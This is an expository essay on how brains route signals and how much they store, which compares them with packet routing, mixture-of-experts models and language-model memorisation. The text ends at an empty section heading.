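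For years, researchers usually assumed that signals take the shortest path. *Models of communication and control for brain networks* (2020) objects that this requires implausible knowledge of the whole network and leaves unused alternative routes that take resources to maintain. On maps of the human brain, shortest paths can leave out more than 80% of the known fibre tracts. *Navigation of brain networks* (2018) found that navigation is nearly as efficient overall without needing a global map. Barjuan, Soriano and Serrano (2023), in *Optimal navigability of weighted human brain connectomes in physical space*, improved navigation further by combining distance with the strength of each link. But navigation still requires a signal to have a destination, and nobody has found how a spike could carry that information.

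### What happens when researchers stimulate a brain

The largest direct test used data from people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains before surgery. In *Communication dynamics in the human connectome shape the cortex-wide propagation*, Seguin, Jedynak and colleagues (2022) analysed the responses to 29,055 single electrical pulses in 550 patients. For 4,989 pairs of regions, they calculated how often a pulse in one region produced a clear response in the other within 800 milliseconds. They compared the results with five measures of communication, computed from a wiring map based on brain scans of 1,000 healthy people.

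Search information predicted the responses best of the five, with a correlation of −0.60. A response was less likely where a wandering signal would be less likely to follow the shortest path. Search information and communicability also best predicted the size of responses between regions with no likely direct link, although there were only 96 such pairs. These results favour models in which signals spread.

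This evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because physical distance had a slightly stronger correlation, at −0.62. After the researchers controlled for distance, the correlation for search information weakened to −0.38. An electrical pulse is also an artificial signal, which may spread more widely than one the brain produces itself. Some responses may not follow separate links at all. *Subsets of cortico-cortical evoked potentials propagate as traveling waves* (2023) found that about 17–30% of responses in 21 patients seemed to move through the brain as waves.

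Shimono and Hatano (2018), in *Efficient communication dynamics on macro-connectome, and the propagation speed*, found that shortest paths strongly predicted how long signals took to travel between areas. This is compatible with a signal spreading along every route at once, because the first part to arrive would have taken the fastest route. Arrival times alone therefore can't show whether the signal also used the other routes.

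Wiring maps may also omit some routes. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded the responses of the others, covering 23,433 pairs. Only 6% of the pairs met their strict standard for a functional connection. Many pairs with a direct link showed no response, while some without one showed a strong response. A simulation based on the worm's wiring map predicted the size of the responses poorly, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse, sometimes acting in less than a second.

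Parallel routes may be more common in people than in other mammals. In *Evidence for increased parallel information transmission in human brain networks*, Griffa, Mach and colleagues (2023) examined the five shortest routes between each pair of regions and counted those that could plausibly carry a message. A message can't gain information as regions relay it, so they included a route only if regions farther from either end shared no more information with that end than nearer regions did. The median was 1.52 routes in humans, 1.33 in macaques and 1.40 in mice. The human distribution had a longer tail, but the differences between medians are small. The median was also higher in mice than in macaques, so the results don't show a steady rise from simpler brains to more complex ones.

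### Short paths and busy hubs

In most brains, a few steps connect any two points. Graham gives an average of about 1.5 links between cortical areas in the macaque and close to 1 in the mouse. Paths between individual neurons are longer. *The CNS connectome of a tadpole larva of Ciona intestinalis* reports an average of 2.7 synapses in the larva of a sea squirt, which has a few hundred neurons at most. The Transmitter's *It’s time to examine neural coding from the message’s point of view* gives an average of about four for the fruit fly.

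Graham predicts that most pairs of neurons in a primate are three or four steps apart. If every neuron had 1,000 outputs and none overlapped, a signal could reach a billion neurons in three steps and a trillion, more than the human brain has, in four. Real outputs overlap a great deal, so the true average number of steps could be higher.

Hubs shorten many of these paths. In many brains the hubs also connect densely with one another, forming what network scientists call a rich club. The fly's rich club includes 30% of its neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. *Communication Efficiency and Congestion of Signal Traffic in Large-Scale Brain Networks* (Mišić, Sporns and McIntosh, 2014) simulated signals moving through a brain network and found that the rich club absorbed the largest share of the traffic. A hub offers a shortcut to a signal that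 leaves along the right connection, but it can also cause congestion, and it gives a signal moving at random more wrong connections to take.

Broadcasting makes better use of hubs. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* measured how much each brain region influenced the others by removing billions of combinations of regions from simulated brains. The best arrangement for communication closely resembled a broadcast over many parallel routes, with rich-club regions the most influential. Because this result comes from a simulation, it doesn't show that living brains communicate this way.

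### The visual streams and blindsight

Parallel routes begin in the eye. When a tennis player watches a serve, separate circuits in the retina extract the ball's location, direction and speed within two or three synapses, according to Nautilus. Most fibres from the eye then go to the lateral geniculate nucleus, or LGN. The LGN is part of the thalamus, a structure near the centre of the brain that relays signals to the cortex. From the LGN, most signals go to the primary visual cortex, V1, at the back of the head.

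Beyond V1, the main routes form two streams. The ventral stream runs along the underside of the brain to the temporal lobe and is important for recognising objects. The dorsal stream runs up to the parietal lobe. Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed in 1982 that it locates objects, and Melvyn Goodale and David Milner argued ten years later that it mainly guides movement.

Goodale and Milner relied heavily on a patient, D.F., whose ventral stream had been damaged by carbon monoxide. She could not report the angle of a slot, but when she posted a card through it, she turned the card to the correct angle. Some people with damage to the parietal lobe have the opposite problem and can recognise objects but can't reach for them accurately. The two streams have many cross-connections, and most everyday actions use both.

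Damage to V1 removes the main input to both streams and leaves people blind in part of their visual field. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues tested a man known as D.B., who had lost part of V1 in an operation. He said he could see nothing in the affected area, but when they asked him to guess, he did far better than chance at pointing to flashes of light there and at telling vertical lines from horizontal ones and an X from an O. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

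The signals must reach the rest of the brain by another route, and there are at least two candidates:

- Some neurons in the LGN bypass V1 and connect directly to other visual areas, including MT, which responds to motion. Michael Schmid and colleagues reported in 2010 that monkeys with V1 damage lost their remaining ability to detect stimuli when the researchers temporarily shut down the LGN.
- Other fibres from the eye go to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain that helps direct the gaze. It connects to the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus, which connects to the cortex. In 2019 Masaharu Kinoshita and colleagues blocked the link between the colliculus and the pulvinar in monkeys with V1 damage, and the animals became worse at looking towards targets in the affected area.

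The experiments used different tasks, so both routes may contribute. In people, Sara Ajina and colleagues found in 2015 that the connection between the LGN and MT was intact in patients with blindsight but not in patients without it. Some patients may also have surviving islands of V1. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is faint conscious vision that people are reluctant to report. His argument is about awareness, so it doesn't weaken the evidence from monkeys about the routes. These routes carry much less detail than V1, so they are a poor substitute for it.

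### Changing the route from moment to moment

The driver's brain can favour the mirror over the road, which a fixed set of parallel routes doesn't explain. One proposal is that the thalamus acts as a gate. It relays signals from the senses, but it also passes signals from one area of the cortex to another, and a round trip between the two can take as little as 9 milliseconds. Graham describes Murray Sherman and Ray Guillery's theory, which divides the connections into "drivers", which carry the message, and more numerous "modulators", which affect whether it gets through. A thin layer of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus can also suppress the relays.

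Experiments have confirmed that the thalamus matters, but they haven't confirmed that it selects routes. In a 2016 study, Huihui Zhou, Robert Schafer and Robert Desimone inactivated part of the pulvinar, a region of the thalamus, in monkeys. Neurons in the connected visual cortex then responded less, and attention affected them less. Slow waves typical of sleep or inattention also increased there. The pulvinar may therefore keep the cortex active in general, and attention may have had less effect because that activity dropped.

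In 2005 Pascal Fries proposed that synchronised rhythms determine which signals have the most influence. Groups of neurons become more and less excitable in regular cycles. At 50 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. Spikes have more effect if they arrive during the excitable part of the cycle, so if two groups send signals to the same target, the one whose rhythm matches the target's will have more influence. The brain could then switch between senders by changing the timing, without changing its wiring.

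Conrado Bosman and colleagues reported supporting evidence from monkeys in 2012. Two objects on a screen activated different parts of V1, both of which sent signals to the same place in a higher visual area. That place synchronised mainly with the part of V1 responding to the object the monkey was attending to. But Marius Schneider and colleagues showed in 2021 that such synchrony can arise simply because the receiving area gets rhythmic input from the sender. It could therefore be a result of successful communication rather than its cause.

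Other evidence for flexible routes is indirect. In 1999 Zoltán Nádasdy and colleagues found that rat neurons fired in repeated sequences, which differed between running and sleep. They had not measured how the neurons were connected, so an unrecorded neuron might have been driving all of them. Papadopoulos, Lynn and colleagues (2020), in *Relations between large-scale brain connectivity and effects of regional stimulation*, found in simulations that the effect of stimulating a region depends on the state of the network's activity as well as its wiring. Neuroscientists broadly agree that the brain changes how signals flow, but they have not established the mechanism.

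### Packets in a data centre

Engineers can specify how a computer network routes messages. Old telephone exchanges reserved a line between two callers for the whole call. In 1964 Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, described a network that would break each message into small blocks of equal size and send them separately over shared links. If a link failed, later blocks could take another route. These blocks are now called packets, and each carries the address of its destination.

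Data centres use the same principle. Each rack of machines has a switch, which typically connects to several higher-level switches, so there are many equally short routes between racks. A common method applies a formula to the sender's and receiver's addresses to choose one route for each transfer, so all its packets follow the same path and arrive in order.

This works well for thousands of small transfers but less well for AI training, in which GPUs exchange a few very large ones. Suppose four transfers start at once and the formula assigns each of them to one of four routes, effectively at random. The chance that they all get different routes is

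4! / 4⁴ = 24/256 ≈ 9%

The rest of the time, at least two of them share a link while another link sits idle. Newer equipment can instead spread the packets of a single transfer over all the routes, and the receiver puts them back in order. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, included this method in its 2025 specification.

### Routing inside a trained model

The packets carry numbers that belong to a trained model, and the model has its own form of routing. In a transformer, attention determines how much each token takes from the others. For every token, the model calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the key of each token it can use, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

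weight of token j = exp(score j) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then adds up the tokens' values in those proportions. In "The dogs that chased the cat were tired", one part of the network might give "dogs" a high weight when it processes "were", although "cat" is nearer. The weights depend on the content, so a new sentence sends information along different routes through the same parameters. Attention resembles a broadcast more than a shortest path, because every token's information is available and the receiving token's weights set how much of it is used.

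A mixture-of-experts layer is more selective. It replaces one large block of the network with several smaller ones, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Usually only the highest-scoring experts process the token. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this token choice and contrasts it with expert choice, in which each expert processes a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens. Mixtral, released in 2023, has 32 such layers and uses two of eight experts in each. With 28 possible pairs per layer, a token has 28³², or about 10⁴⁶, possible routes through the model.

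Researchers disagree about how well the name "expert" fits, since it suggests that one expert handles law and another chemistry. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts do narrow jobs. Those in early layers join parts of words, those in middle layers deal with syntax, deeper ones retrieve knowledge of a subject, and those in late layers enforce formatting. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) distinguishes experts that mainly process one language from those that process several.

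*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), by contrast, describes a "standing committee" of experts that models use whatever the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick studied five models in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) and found that tokens with similar internal representations go to similar experts. This follows from the router's design, since the router only multiplies a token's representation by a fixed set of weights. The routing patterns were hard for people to interpret, and deep layers often used nearly the same experts for unrelated inputs.

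These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. An expert can respond reliably to closing brackets or verb endings without corresponding to any school subject. Wang and colleagues trace the specialisation to the model's learned representations, but they don't show that the experts are interchangeable.

In large models, the experts are often on different GPUs, so the router's choice of expert determines where the data centre has to send packets. The network routes those packets separately, and its choice of cable doesn't change the model's answer, although the choice of expert can.

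### Is the brain more like the internet than a computer?

Graham argues in his book *An Internet in Your Head* that neuroscience needs the internet as a new metaphor for the brain. In his 2023 paper, he is more cautious and suggests using it alongside the computer metaphor. Neuroscientists usually ask what a neuron's activity represents, and he wants them also to ask where a message goes, how it avoids collisions and what happens if it gets lost. The internet handles these problems with short paths and shared links, without a central controller. Brains have at least the short paths, and apparently they have no central controller either.

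An internet receiver sends back small acknowledgements, and the sender repeats any packet that isn't acknowledged. Graham proposes that the many connections from the cortex back to the thalamus might do something similar, which would help explain why the brain maintains such long loops. He presents this as a hypothesis without direct evidence.

Packets are harder to find in the brain. *Effects of packetization on communication dynamics in brain networks* simulated them on the wiring of mammals' brains. Breaking signals into packets sped up routing strategies that balance speed against the information they require, slowed down random walks, and made no difference to shortest paths. Packets could therefore be useful to a brain that already had a reasonably good way of routing them. Graham concedes in *Routing in the brain* that brains don't appear able to share lists of routes as internet routers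 do. *How does the human visual system compare the speeds* adds that the brain's code for visual information may be specific to the tract that carries it, whereas any internet link can carry any packet.

Internet senders increase their rate gradually and cut it sharply when packets go missing. The Salk Institute (2017) reported that a similar rule describes how synapses strengthen and weaken. But this rule controls how much traffic a link carries, not which route a signal takes.

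The internet is more useful as a source of questions about the brain than as a description of it. A router is supposed to deliver a packet's contents unchanged, while a neuron combines thousands of inputs and sends on something new. A mixture-of-experts model is a closer comparison in that respect, because its routes also determine what it computes. Computers can route signals over many paths, but they do it differently from the brain, using addresses in networks and learned scores in mixture-of-experts models. A standard transformer can send a signal back through earlier stages only by writing another token, whereas the brain can do so at any moment.

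## How much a brain can store

The connections that carry signals through the brain also store what it has learned, so their number and the precision of their strengths limit how much it can store. Published estimates range from about 10⁹ to about 6 × 10¹⁹ bits, excluding von Neumann's figure for a lifetime's input.

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Storage capacity is the most information that the brain's physical parts could hold. A brain may actually store much less, and a person can recall less still. Researchers estimate capacity by counting and measuring synapses, and they estimate recall with memory tests. Nobody has found a way to measure directly how much a brain stores.

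### The precision of one synapse

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex and hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, are on spines, tiny bulbs that stick out from a dendrite. A synapse with a larger spine head is usually stronger. If spine heads came in only two sizes, each synapse could store one bit. A synapse could store more if the brain controlled the size of its spine head more finely.

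An axon sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes, and the same dendrite responds, so learning should make them the same size. Any difference between the two shows how imprecisely the brain sets the size of a synapse. In 2015 Bartol, Bromer and colleagues used this idea in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They examined a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of hippocampus from an adult rat, reconstructed from electron microscope images, and found ten such pairs.

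Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) analysed the same block again in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*. For each pair, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the two head volumes divided by their mean. The median was 0.12, so the two heads typically differed by about 17% of their average volume. Pairs of large spines matched about as closely as pairs of small ones. When four people measured the same spines, their results varied by only about 0.01, so measurement error explains little of the mismatch.

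The block had 288 complete spine heads, and the largest had 163 times the volume of the smallest. Samavat and colleagues sorted them by size and grouped each head with the smallest one that it matched to within 0.12. This produced 24 groups, which they treated as 24 distinguishable strengths. If every strength were equally common, a synapse would store

log₂ 24 = 4.59 bits

The strengths were not equally common. The fullest group had 36 heads, three times its equal share. Allowing for this reduces the figure to 4.1 bits, using Shannon's formula for information, in which p is the share of heads in each group:

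H = sum of p × log₂(1/p)

Bartol and colleagues had found 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits, by covering the range of sizes with overlapping bell curves. Their method is more sensitive to unusual spines than the 2024 method. Adding one very large spine from an earlier data set raises their count to 39, but the 2024 count only to 25. The effect on the number of bits is smaller, because doubling the number of sizes adds only one bit. The small sample is a more serious weakness, because with ten pairs the standard error on the 24 sizes is 5.4.

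The calculation would also give 4.1 bits if chance had set the size of every spine, provided the spread of sizes were the same. The figure therefore measures how much a synapse could store, but doesn't show whether it has stored anything useful. A single spike also can't convey the whole value to the receiving neuron, because a synapse often releases no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculated that the precision they observed requires averaging a synapse's activity over several minutes.

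### From one synapse to the whole brain

Pakkenberg's estimate of 150 trillion synapses in the human neocortex gives a total of

1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 4.7 bits ≈ 7 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 88 terabytes

In publicising the 2015 study, the Salk Institute said the brain could store at least a petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes. At 4.7 bits per synapse, that would take 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, more than ten times Pakkenberg's figure. Even 10¹⁵ synapses, the top of the usual range for the whole brain, would hold about 590 terabytes.

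The estimate of bits per synapse is also uncertain, because it comes from one small part of one rat's brain. In 2018 Cailey Bromer and colleagues applied the 2015 method to the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring part of the rat hippocampus, and found only 6.5 distinguishable sizes, or 2.7 bits. After stimulating the synapses strongly enough to cause lasting changes, they found 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. A synapse's capacity therefore varies between regions and can change with recent activity.

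Results from the mouse suggest an even lower figure for the cortex. In 2022 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues studied pairs of synapses that connected the same two neurons in mouse visual cortex. They described each synapse as either small or large, with continuous variation in size around each of those two states. The synapses in a pair were usually both small or both large, but their continuous variation did not match. If learning controls only whether a synapse is small or large, these synapses store about one bit each, and 150 trillion of them would hold about 19 terabytes.

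Counting other omitted forms of storage could raise the total. The brain can also store information in which neurons it connects. If a cortical neuron could freely choose 10,000 of the 100,000 axons within its reach, that choice could store about 47,000 bits, or 4.7 bits per synapse, as much as the synapses' strengths store. The real figure must be lower, because neurons can change only some of their connections and development determines much of the wiring. Samavat and colleagues also mention chemical changes inside the cell, which spine size may not reflect.

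Merkle objected more generally that a large number of synapses doesn't show that all of them contribute to memory. The brain is highly redundant, so some synapses may do the same work as their neighbours, and others may control breathing or keep the eyes steady. He therefore preferred an estimate based on what people can remember.

### What people can remember

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, made that estimate. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he treated memory as a channel that carries information from the past to the present. He used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took a test. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory could help. People who had not encountered the material could guess some answers, so he counted only the improvement over their scores.

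Landauer divided the information people retained by the time they spent studying and got about two bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would take in about 3 billion bits in 70 years, before any forgetting. He also estimated how fast people lose old memories and how much information they need for the things they can do. For example, he used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each word. All his estimates were around 10⁹ bits, or roughly 125 megabytes.

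Later writers have misreported this result. Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, attributes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bits to Landauer, and a teaching slide from the University of Central Arkansas gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. These ranges look more like capacity estimates based on synapse counts.

Experiments with pictures are among the best evidence that people can remember a great deal. In 1973 the psychologist Lionel Standing showed people as many as 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. He then showed them pairs containing one old picture and one new one, and they chose the old one 83% of the time. In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people pictures of 2,500 objects over five and a half hours, then tested them with similar pairs. They were right 92% of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 88% when it showed another object of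 the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state or position. They had evidently remembered details as well as the general subject.

To convert such scores into bits, Landauer imagined that memory gives each picture a random code of b bits. A new picture seems familiar if its code happens to match one already in memory, and the person then has to guess. After someone has seen N pictures, the expected score is

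share correct = 1 − ½ × (1 − e^(−N/2ᵇ))

For Brady's 2,500 pictures and score of 92%, b is 13.8 bits per picture. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) give the same figure in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* and note that it falls within Landauer's range of 10 to 14 bits per item. For Standing's 10,000 pictures, the formula gives about 14.5 bits. Brady's participants stored at least 2,500 × 13.8 = 34,500 bits in five and a half hours, or 1.7 bits a second, which is close to Landauer's rate.

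These codes are the smallest that would explain the scores, and they don't describe how the brain stores a picture. If a test never requires the colour of a cup, it doesn't measure whether a person remembers that colour. Brady's harder comparisons need a few more bits per object, and a still harder test might reveal more. Landauer's estimate of a billion bits is reasonable for what people can show they know, but it could be much too low for everything the brain stores.

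Mollica and Piantadosi's own estimate for language is consistent with a total of this size. They calculated how far learning narrows down the possibilities for each part of a language:

| Part of language | Best estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 |
| Sounds of 40,000 words and idioms | 400,000 |
| Meanings of those words and idioms | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
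| Grammar | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, a little over 1% of Landauer's figure. It depends mostly on the estimate for meaning, which assumes that each word has a position along 300 dimensions and that learning supplies one bit per dimension. Different assumptions give totals from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, all well below Landauer's billion.

### What a network can retrieve

Researchers can also study storage at a level between synapse size and a person's test score, by asking how much a network can retrieve from its connections. The physicist John Hopfield introduced a simple model of this in 1982. Each unit in the model is either on or off and connects to every other unit. To store a pattern, the network strengthens connections between units in the same state and weakens those between units in different states. It stores further patterns by adding their changes to the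 same connections.

To recall a pattern, the network starts with a damaged copy. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on or off according to the total. If the network isn't storing too many patterns, the units settle into the original one. But each stored pattern interferes with the others. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that recall of random patterns breaks down above about 0.138 patterns per unit.

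A network of 1,000 units can therefore store about 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 138,000 bits. It has about a million connections, counting each direction separately, so it stores about 0.14 bits per connection. This limit depends on the learning rule. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner showed that no rule could store more than about two random patterns per unit, or two bits per connection, even if the connections could have any strength.

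The totals for 150 trillion synapses vary widely with the assumption:

| Assumption | Bits per synapse | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield's learning rule | 0.14 | 2.6 terabytes |
| Small or large, as in mouse cortex | 1 | 19 terabytes |
| Gardner's bound | 2 | 38 terabytes |
| Rat dentate gyrus | 2.7 | 51 terabytes |
| Bartol's rat hippocampus | 4.7 | 88 terabytes |

If the brain worked like these networks, it could not use all of the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues found. But real neurons differ from Hopfield's units, and their dendrites might let them store more than Gardner's simple threshold units can. Most real neurons are also silent at any moment, and a network can store many more patterns when few units are active in each, although each pattern then contains less information.

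In *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing patterns*, Fan and Mysore (2024) criticise dividing a network's total information by its number of connections. In a version of Hopfield's network with continuous values, they found that connections together held more information about the stored patterns than the sum of what each held separately. Similarly, if someone records only the sum and the difference of two digits, either number alone leaves several possibilities, but together they identify both digits. Measuring synapses one at a time could therefore underestimate how much the brain stores, but the information they hold jointly doesn't raise the physical capacity. A thousand synapses with 24 possible sizes each can't hold more than 4,590 bits in total, however the brain combines them.

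### Astrocytes as a possible second store

Each connection in Hopfield's network joins two units. Later networks called dense associative memories store far more patterns per neuron by letting larger groups of units interact, but a synapse normally joins only two neurons. In 2025 Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov proposed that astrocytes, cells that support neurons, could make these larger interactions possible in the brain. An astrocyte's fine branches wrap around synapses, and Slotine says in The Brighter Side of News article *MIT study suggests astrocytes play key role in brain memory storage* that one astrocyte can contact hundreds of thousands of them.

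In the model, a branch of the astrocyte detects activity at the synapse it surrounds. Calcium signals then spread to other branches and alter the synapses there. Activity between neurons A and B can therefore affect the connection between C and D, so a single interaction can involve four neurons. The number of patterns such a network can store may grow with the cube of the number of neurons, whereas in Hopfield's network it grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

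The extra storage requires many more adjustable parts. A fully connected network of 1,000 neurons has about a million synapses, each with an astrocyte branch. The model can adjust the link between any two branches, which makes about a trillion links. The number of bits per link stays roughly constant as the network grows, so the model's large capacity comes from having more links.

Nobody has shown that real astrocytes can adjust so many links independently, or keep them adjusted for years. In experiments, memory suffers when astrocytes can't communicate normally with neurons. That is good evidence that astrocytes help the brain form memories, but they also supply nutrients and clear away neurotransmitters, so they could be necessary for memory without storing any of it. If the model is right, estimates based only on synapses are too low, by an amount that depends on how astrocytes are connected.

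### An estimate thousands of times higher

The highest recent estimate of the brain's storage capacity is 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ bits. Ma and Guo (2025) explained it in the preprint *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*. They published the same figure in *National Science Review* in 2026, according to Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency*.

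Ma and Guo simulated small clusters of neurons, which they call neural spheres. After they triggered spikes at chosen moments, most clusters settled into a repeating pattern of activity, and different starting moments could produce different patterns. Ma and Guo treated each pattern as something the cluster could store. The number of patterns, and so the capacity, depends on the smallest difference in timing that counts.

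The preprint sets the smallest time step at the Planck time, 5.39 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which it treats as the physical limit. An interval of 10 milliseconds contains 1.9 × 10⁴¹ Planck times, so specifying one of them takes 137 bits. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it would take fewer than 7. The preprint acknowledges that infinitely fine timing would give infinite storage, which shows that the result depends very little on anything measured in a brain. Ion channels and synapses are far too noisy for a neuron to use timing differences anywhere near the Planck time.

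This assumption also affects their lower estimate of 8.24 petabytes. They assumed 86 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, so the lower estimate amounts to about 153 bits per synapse, most of which could come from the timing alone. The higher estimate amounts to about 139,000 bits per synapse. For that estimate, they assumed that clusters of five neurons combine into larger clusters, which combine again over several levels, and that the number of possible patterns multiplies each time.

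The simulations were much more modest. The most complete set used five neurons and 221,551 starting conditions, with start times at least 0.1 milliseconds apart. Even if every starting condition had produced a different pattern, the cluster's patterns would have carried less than 18 bits of information about the input, or about 3.6 bits per neuron.

A system can also respond differently to different inputs without storing them. Ma and Guo's cluster has to receive the original input again to retrieve a pattern, so much of the information may be in the input. A piano, similarly, can play an enormous number of tunes without storing them. Ma and Guo add that the computation their capacity implies would need at least 2.37 watts, just under the roughly 3 watts that the brain spends on computing and communication. Any smaller capacity would need less power, so it would also fall under 3 watts.

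### Whether experience needs more bits than the brain has

Knight uses an estimate of capacity to argue that the brain can't be a digital computer. His argument starts with someone drinking red wine on a beach. If the person had been drinking white wine a moment earlier, the taste of red would be a surprise, even though the senses would be receiving the same input. Conscious experience therefore depends on what came before. Knight concludes that specifying a person's present experience requires all the information from every earlier moment.

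He puts one moment of sensation at about 200,000 bits, of which touch accounts for 150,000 and vision for 25,000. At 15 moments a second, day and night for 100 years, the total is

47.3 billion moments × 200,000 bits ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁵ bits

He then multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses and 4.7 bits to get a capacity of 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, which is about 3.4 times too small. Since classical storage appears insufficient, he suggests that the brain may compute non-classically, that consciousness may not come entirely from the brain, or that current estimates of the brain's capacity may be wrong.

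The lifetime total depends heavily on its assumptions. For touch, Knight counts 10 new bits at every moment from each of 15,000 patches of skin, although most of a person's skin feels much the same from one moment to the next, and neighbouring patches often feel alike. Cutting the touch figure to a tenth brings the total down to about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ bits, which would fit within his own estimate of capacity. His count also includes every hour of sleep.

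A larger problem with the reasoning is that something can depend on its whole history without keeping a record of it. A bank balance depends on every payment into or out of the account, but many different histories lead to the same balance. To be surprised by red wine, a person needs to remember that the last sip was white, but not every sensation since birth. Knight says that explicit memory isn't necessary, but his calculation works only if every difference in a person's past leaves its own distinguishable trace in the present, and he offers no evidence that it does.

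If the brain did have too few synapses for what it stores, it would need more storage than this estimate allows. It could still be a digital computer, because digital computers can have as much memory as people are willing to build.

### Whether anyone fills the capacity in a lifetime

How long it would take to fill the brain depends on how much of its input it keeps. With a capacity of 7 × 10¹⁴ bits and 16 waking hours a day, the results are:

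| Information the brain keeps | Bits a second | Time to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's rate for lasting memory | 2 | 17 million years |
| Zheng and Meister's rate for behaviour | 10 | 3.4 million years |
| Compressed high-definition video | 5 million | 6.7 years |
| Raw signals from the cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | About 8 days |

A brain that recorded everything it saw, even as efficiently as compressed video, would be full before the age of seven. If it kept only what people can later recall, at two bits a second, it would take about 490,000 years to fill even the much lower capacity set by Hopfield's learning rule.

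The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold at most 6 billion bits. That is too few to specify separately the strength of each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, so experience and chance must set most of them. In 2014 Geoffrey Hinton pointed out that people live for only about 10⁹ seconds, so experience would have to supply around 100,000 pieces of information a second to determine them all. He thought only the senses could provide so much. Much of what the brain stores may therefore be general knowledge of how things look, sound and move, which people use constantly but can't recite in a memory test.

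Landauer speculated that the unused capacity also lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively. With a capacity of 7 × 10¹⁴ bits, the brain has about 700,000 bits for every bit he estimated people can recall. Hopfield's model gives his idea some support, because a network that is far from full can recover a pattern from a more badly damaged copy than a network near its limit can.

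## How much a computer and a trained model can store

A brain keeps most of what it knows in its synapses, but an AI system has three places to store information. Files and databases can grow as long as someone buys more disks. Five 20-terabyte disks hold more than the 88 terabytes estimated for the human neocortex from Bartol's figure. A model's parameters are a smaller store. The designer chooses its size before training, and its contents change only when someone trains the model. The context window is the text the model can take in at once, including its own output so far. Its contents disappear after the task unless a program saves them.

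Disks are so cheap that their capacity is rarely a problem. But a file affects a model's answers only after a program copies some of it into the context window or someone trains the model on it. The capacity of the parameters and the context window therefore matters more.

### Measuring what the parameters hold

A model's file size is a poor measure of how much information the model holds. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) compares versions of the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral. With 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 96.8 gigabytes and averages 72.7% on eight tests. Storing the experts' weights in 3 bits each shrinks the model to 19.3 gigabytes and lowers the average only to 70.9%. At 2 bits, the average falls to 58.7%.

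Test scores can't show how many bits a model has stored either, because the model can work out some answers without having stored them. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on random strings. These have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was a random choice from 2,048. Such a choice contains 11 bits, so a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, the researchers checked what probability the model gave to each correct token. With the model's help, a token of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to write down. If training has raised the probability from 1/2,048 to 1/4, the token takes 2 bits instead of 11, so the model has stored the other 9. For a whole set of strings:

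bits stored = bits in the strings − bits needed to write them down with the model's help

The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps. They memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of bits stored rose to a ceiling, which the researchers took as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, or 3.7 per parameter. The researchers' overall estimate was about 3.6 bits per parameter. These models used 16-bit numbers, and switching to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits added no capacity.

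The researchers also used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though not for the random strings. They tested how well someone could tell from its predictions whether a text was in its training data, which gets harder as the data outgrow the model's capacity. On a scale where 50 is guessing, a formula fitted to smaller models predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95 for three amounts of data, and the actual scores were 55, 71 and 96. This indirectly supports applying the capacity estimate to larger models.

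### Why the measurements differ

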